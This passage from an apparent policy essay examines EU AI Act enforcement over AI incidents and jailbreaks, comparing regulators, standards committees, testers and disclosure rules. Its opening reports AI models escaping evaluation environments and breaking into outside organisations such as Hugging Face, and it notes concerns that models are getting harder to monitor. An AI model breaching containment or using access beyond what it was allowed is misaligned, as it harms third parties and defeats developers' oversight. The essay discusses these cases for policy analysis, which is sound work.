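The first real test concerns models that escaped from their developers' evaluations, rather than jailbreaks. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’*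 (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

The scientific panel contributed questions, and the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists what the Office asked about: every instance of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

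Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the duty may not cover future ones. The dispute matters less for jailbreaks, since outside researchers mostly attack models that customers can already use.

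In late November, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission was still gathering information. Jailbreaks spread faster than that, but the Office could not demand anything before August, and these were its first cases. The Office is also small. Before its powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

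### Whose definition of "safe"?

A second weakness is that the Office still relies on concepts the providers chose, and more staff would not change that. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier*, points out that each company decides what "safe" means, which test counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted a refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice, but a reader could easily mistake it for a technical necessity.

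GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* similarly argues that methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risks differ so much that the Office can hardly compare providers. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders that objects to resting the most demanding duties on companies' declarations about themselves. With jailbreaks, a provider that reports a 2% attack success rate may be worse protected than one that reports 10%, if the first provider chose attacks that were easier to block and a stricter definition of success.

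The EU generally replies that the Act is strong enough. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) gives the argument that companies must assess and reduce risks or face massive fines or even bans. But fines for excessive risk work only if the risk is measured accurately. Article 92 is a better answer because it lets the Office run its own tests, with its own requests and its own grader. It is doubtful that the Office can do this often enough with its present staff.

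Martino Lena proposes a public list, owned by the regulator, of the value judgements a developer has to make. Providers would have to disclose each choice but could still choose as they like. GovAI recommends standardised reports, evaluations of how well safeguards withstand misuse, and capability thresholds tied to named responses. GovAI's approach is more useful for jailbreaks because two companies' figures become comparable when they use the same grader, but not when they only explain why they picked different ones.

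### Providers acting together

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice meet in a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office. According to the European Commission, the taskforce is meant to help apply the Code coherently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a July 2026 discussion of "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider proceeding because a competitor has deployed something potentially unsafe. The Office told the signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

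The Taskforce could deal with a class of jailbreaks in much the same way. Within days of publication, the Office could call the signatories together and say that it thinks the class undermines their earlier tests, so they should update their model reports. Few companies would ignore the Office, which chairs the Taskforce and can also open proceedings against them. But the Taskforce has no power to amend the Code, excuse a signatory from the Act or bind a company that never signed, such as Meta. The Code comes up for review at least every two years, and signatories may withdraw at any time, as the European Commission explains.

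Competition law also limits what providers can agree on. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it reported the cartel. AI providers may warn one another about an attack or agree on a common test, but they may not agree that nobody will install a defence before the law demands it.

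### Standards committees

Standards committees are slow, and their legitimacy is also a problem. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private associations write them. In 2024 it held that the public has an overriding interest in free access to these standards, which is hard to reconcile with selling them.

Casarosa (2024), in *The risk of unreliable standards*, objects that CEN and CENELEC receive the Commission's standardisation requests and also sit permanently on the advisory forum that the Commission consults about those requests. ENISA, which knows far more about attacks, is only one member of the same forum. The Commission may write common specifications itself if the standards fail to appear, but Casarosa finds no timetable for revising them and little room for outsiders to take part.

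The double role is less worrying than it looks, because the forum only advises and the Commission reviews a harmonised standard before giving it legal effect. A committee with members from many countries also has a better claim to set rules for a whole industry than a few attack specialists do. The lack of a timetable is more serious, because a broken defence could stay in the text for years without anyone deciding to keep it.

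### The candidates compared

Independent testers such as FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute are the quickest to find out whether an attack works, but their results bind nobody until a court or regulator adopts them, as one might adopt FAR.AI's Minimal Standard. Testers also often depend on the companies whose models they test for access. Martino Lena mentions that Anthropic did not let the UK institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release.

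| Who decides | When they act | Expertise in attacks | Independence from providers | Whom they can bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts with expert witnesses | After harm, often years later | Borrowed | High, though experts may have ties | The parties |
| Data protection authorities | Days for an urgent order, often years for a fine | Uneven | High | Organisations that handle personal data |
| AI Office and scientific panel | On their own initiative, a complaint or an alert; months so far | Strong panel, few staff | High, but reliant on providers' information | Providers of general-purpose models |
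| Standards committees | After years of drafting | Good, much of it from industry | Mixed | Nobody directly; followers gain a presumption |
| Providers acting together | Within days, if they want to | Very high | None | Nobody, except by contract |
| Independent testers | Days or weeks after publication | Very high | Depends on funding and access | Nobody |

No candidate combines speed, expertise and legal force. It makes sense for testers to establish the facts and for an authority to decide what follows from them, provided that a tester's claim can become something the authority may rely on.

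### From a claim to an accepted fact

Before the baseline rises, someone other than the discoverer has to make the attack work. Replication takes few resources, and this field badly needs it. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) introduced a stricter way of grading answers and found that many jailbreaks with impressive reported results produced vague or useless replies. Replication can also fail because the provider blocked the published wording overnight, and the second team may then wrongly conclude that the attack never worked. Providers should therefore keep the version that the researchers attacked available to whoever checks the claim.

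People rate severity inconsistently even in software security, which has a common scale from 0 to 10, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Wunder and colleagues, in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), asked 59 users to rate flaws they had rated before, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings the second time. Ratings of jailbreaks would probably be even less consistent, because a jailbreak's severity depends so much on the product.

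The software scale is a partial solution because it separates a flaw's general features from its effects in a particular setting. A central body could grade each jailbreak class by what it defeats, how much skill it takes and how many models it works on. Each provider would then work out what an attacker could do with its own product.

The other providers also have to hear about it. In software, the CERT Coordination Center passes reports to all affected vendors and normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not they have a patch. The largest AI companies share information about vulnerabilities through an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The lock company is not a member, so it would depend on its supplier or the newspapers.

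### Should publication count at all?

Publication puts pressure on vendors. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Google's Project Zero, which publishes flaws after a 90-day deadline, reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix them in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Project Zero's figures are weaker evidence, because vendors had other reasons to improve. Neither source proves that the law needs to add pressure, since most of it came from customers and the fear of attacks.

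Providers would have more reason to prevent the publication of attacks if publication also raised the legal baseline. In 2013 Volkswagen obtained an injunction from the English High Court against academics who had broken the cipher in a widely used car immobiliser, although they had told the chip's maker about nine months before they planned to publish. Their paper came out two years late, with one sentence removed. AI companies can restrict publication without going to court by paying researchers to keep their findings confidential. OpenAI's 2025 reward programme for biological jailbreaks bound participants to confidentiality. There are good safety reasons for this, but it would also give the company a legal advantage under a rule that counts only published attacks.

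Giving papers legal weight might also encourage trivial ones. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used in billions of devices, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many written with AI. Fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 had described a real flaw. A legal rule would bring researchers only attention, not money, so the problem might be smaller. But a provider would still have to check each paper, and a small provider could spend more time on this than on its safeguards.

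Rivals and investors could also exploit the rule. In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published claims about flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical, having bet that the company's shares would fall. The shares dropped about 5% that day. University of Michigan researchers disputed part of the evidence, and St. Jude sued. But in January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed vulnerabilities in the devices' home transmitter, and later that year it approved a security update for some 465,000 pacemakers. Muddy Waters was right about an important part of its claims, so a rule that ignored interested parties would have missed a real danger. If the rule had accepted the claims unchecked, though, the firm could have changed the legal standard just by publishing them, while profiting from the fall in the share price.

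These cases suggest that publication of an attack should place a smaller duty on the provider than confirmation does. After a credible paper appears, the provider should have to test its own product promptly, which is a small burden if the claim is false. The duty to contain the attack should start when the provider's own test or an independent one succeeds. A private report should count the same as a published one, because otherwise the provider gains by keeping researchers quiet. Compensation is different because, under the development risk defence, a court has to ask what people could have known, regardless of who had confirmed it.

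### A standing body

Several governments want new institutions for AI safety. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that two US senators introduced a bill in September 2026 for a permanent AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. None of these plans is specifically about jailbreaks, but any of the proposed bodies could take on the task of deciding when the baseline has risen.

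Such a body would run something like the CISA catalogue of exploited flaws, but with its own laboratory. In the door lock case, it might confirm by day 5 that the attack works on several assistants and declare it serious for any product that controls a lock. Makers would then have to require a code or switch off voice unlocking. The body would test the day-45 defence against attackers who know how it works. Once two makers had used the defence successfully for a few months, it would declare the defence due and set a date. It could act faster only with advance notice, which the panel on the lattice results had.

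The strongest objection to an official list of attacks is that companies would treat an attack's absence from it as permission to ignore that attack. A provider can argue that a missing attack is not serious, and judges unsure about the technology may well agree. Every backlog would then lower the baseline, and backlogs are likely. In February 2024, NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which many companies use to decide what to patch, stopped analysing most new flaws for months. In April 2025, the CVE register, on which the database depends, nearly lost its American government funding before CISA extended the contract at the last moment.

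A legislature could let a declaration add duties without treating the lack of one as proof of anything. If the body has said nothing by the time of independent confirmation, default deadlines could run from that date. This would answer most of the objection in law, but perhaps less of it in practice, because a company's lawyers will still look at the list first.

EU law also limits which decisions a jailbreak body could make. Since its 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the Court of Justice has not allowed EU institutions to hand wide political discretion to outside bodies. But in 2014 it let the EU's securities regulator ban short selling in emergencies, because the legislation set precise conditions. A jailbreak body could probably order containment on similarly narrow terms. Deciding how much inconvenience all customers should bear for a safer product is more political, so the Commission would probably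 have to do that on the body's advice.

### How to tell which arrangement works better

Legislators could compare the candidates for this role before setting up any institution. They could take thirty classes of jailbreak from the past few years and give several groups only the evidence that existed 30 days after each was published. The groups might be drawn from the scientific panel, a standards committee, court-appointed experts and independent testers. Each group would say which classes were serious and which defences were ready. Researchers would then check the answers against what had happened a year later, and record how long each group took and how often two groups of the same kind disagreed.

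The experiment would measure judgement, but measuring authority requires real cases. The most useful figures would be how many days passed between confirmation and containment, what share of products were still vulnerable to the attack after 90 days, and how many declarations the body later had to withdraw. Researchers should also count how many attacks outsiders report each year, and how many of these attacks providers keep secret. If containment got faster but outsiders all but stopped reporting attacks, the arrangement would be failing and its own statistics would not show it. Comparing signatories of the Code with other providers would be easier but less convincing, because the companies that signed may already have been more careful.
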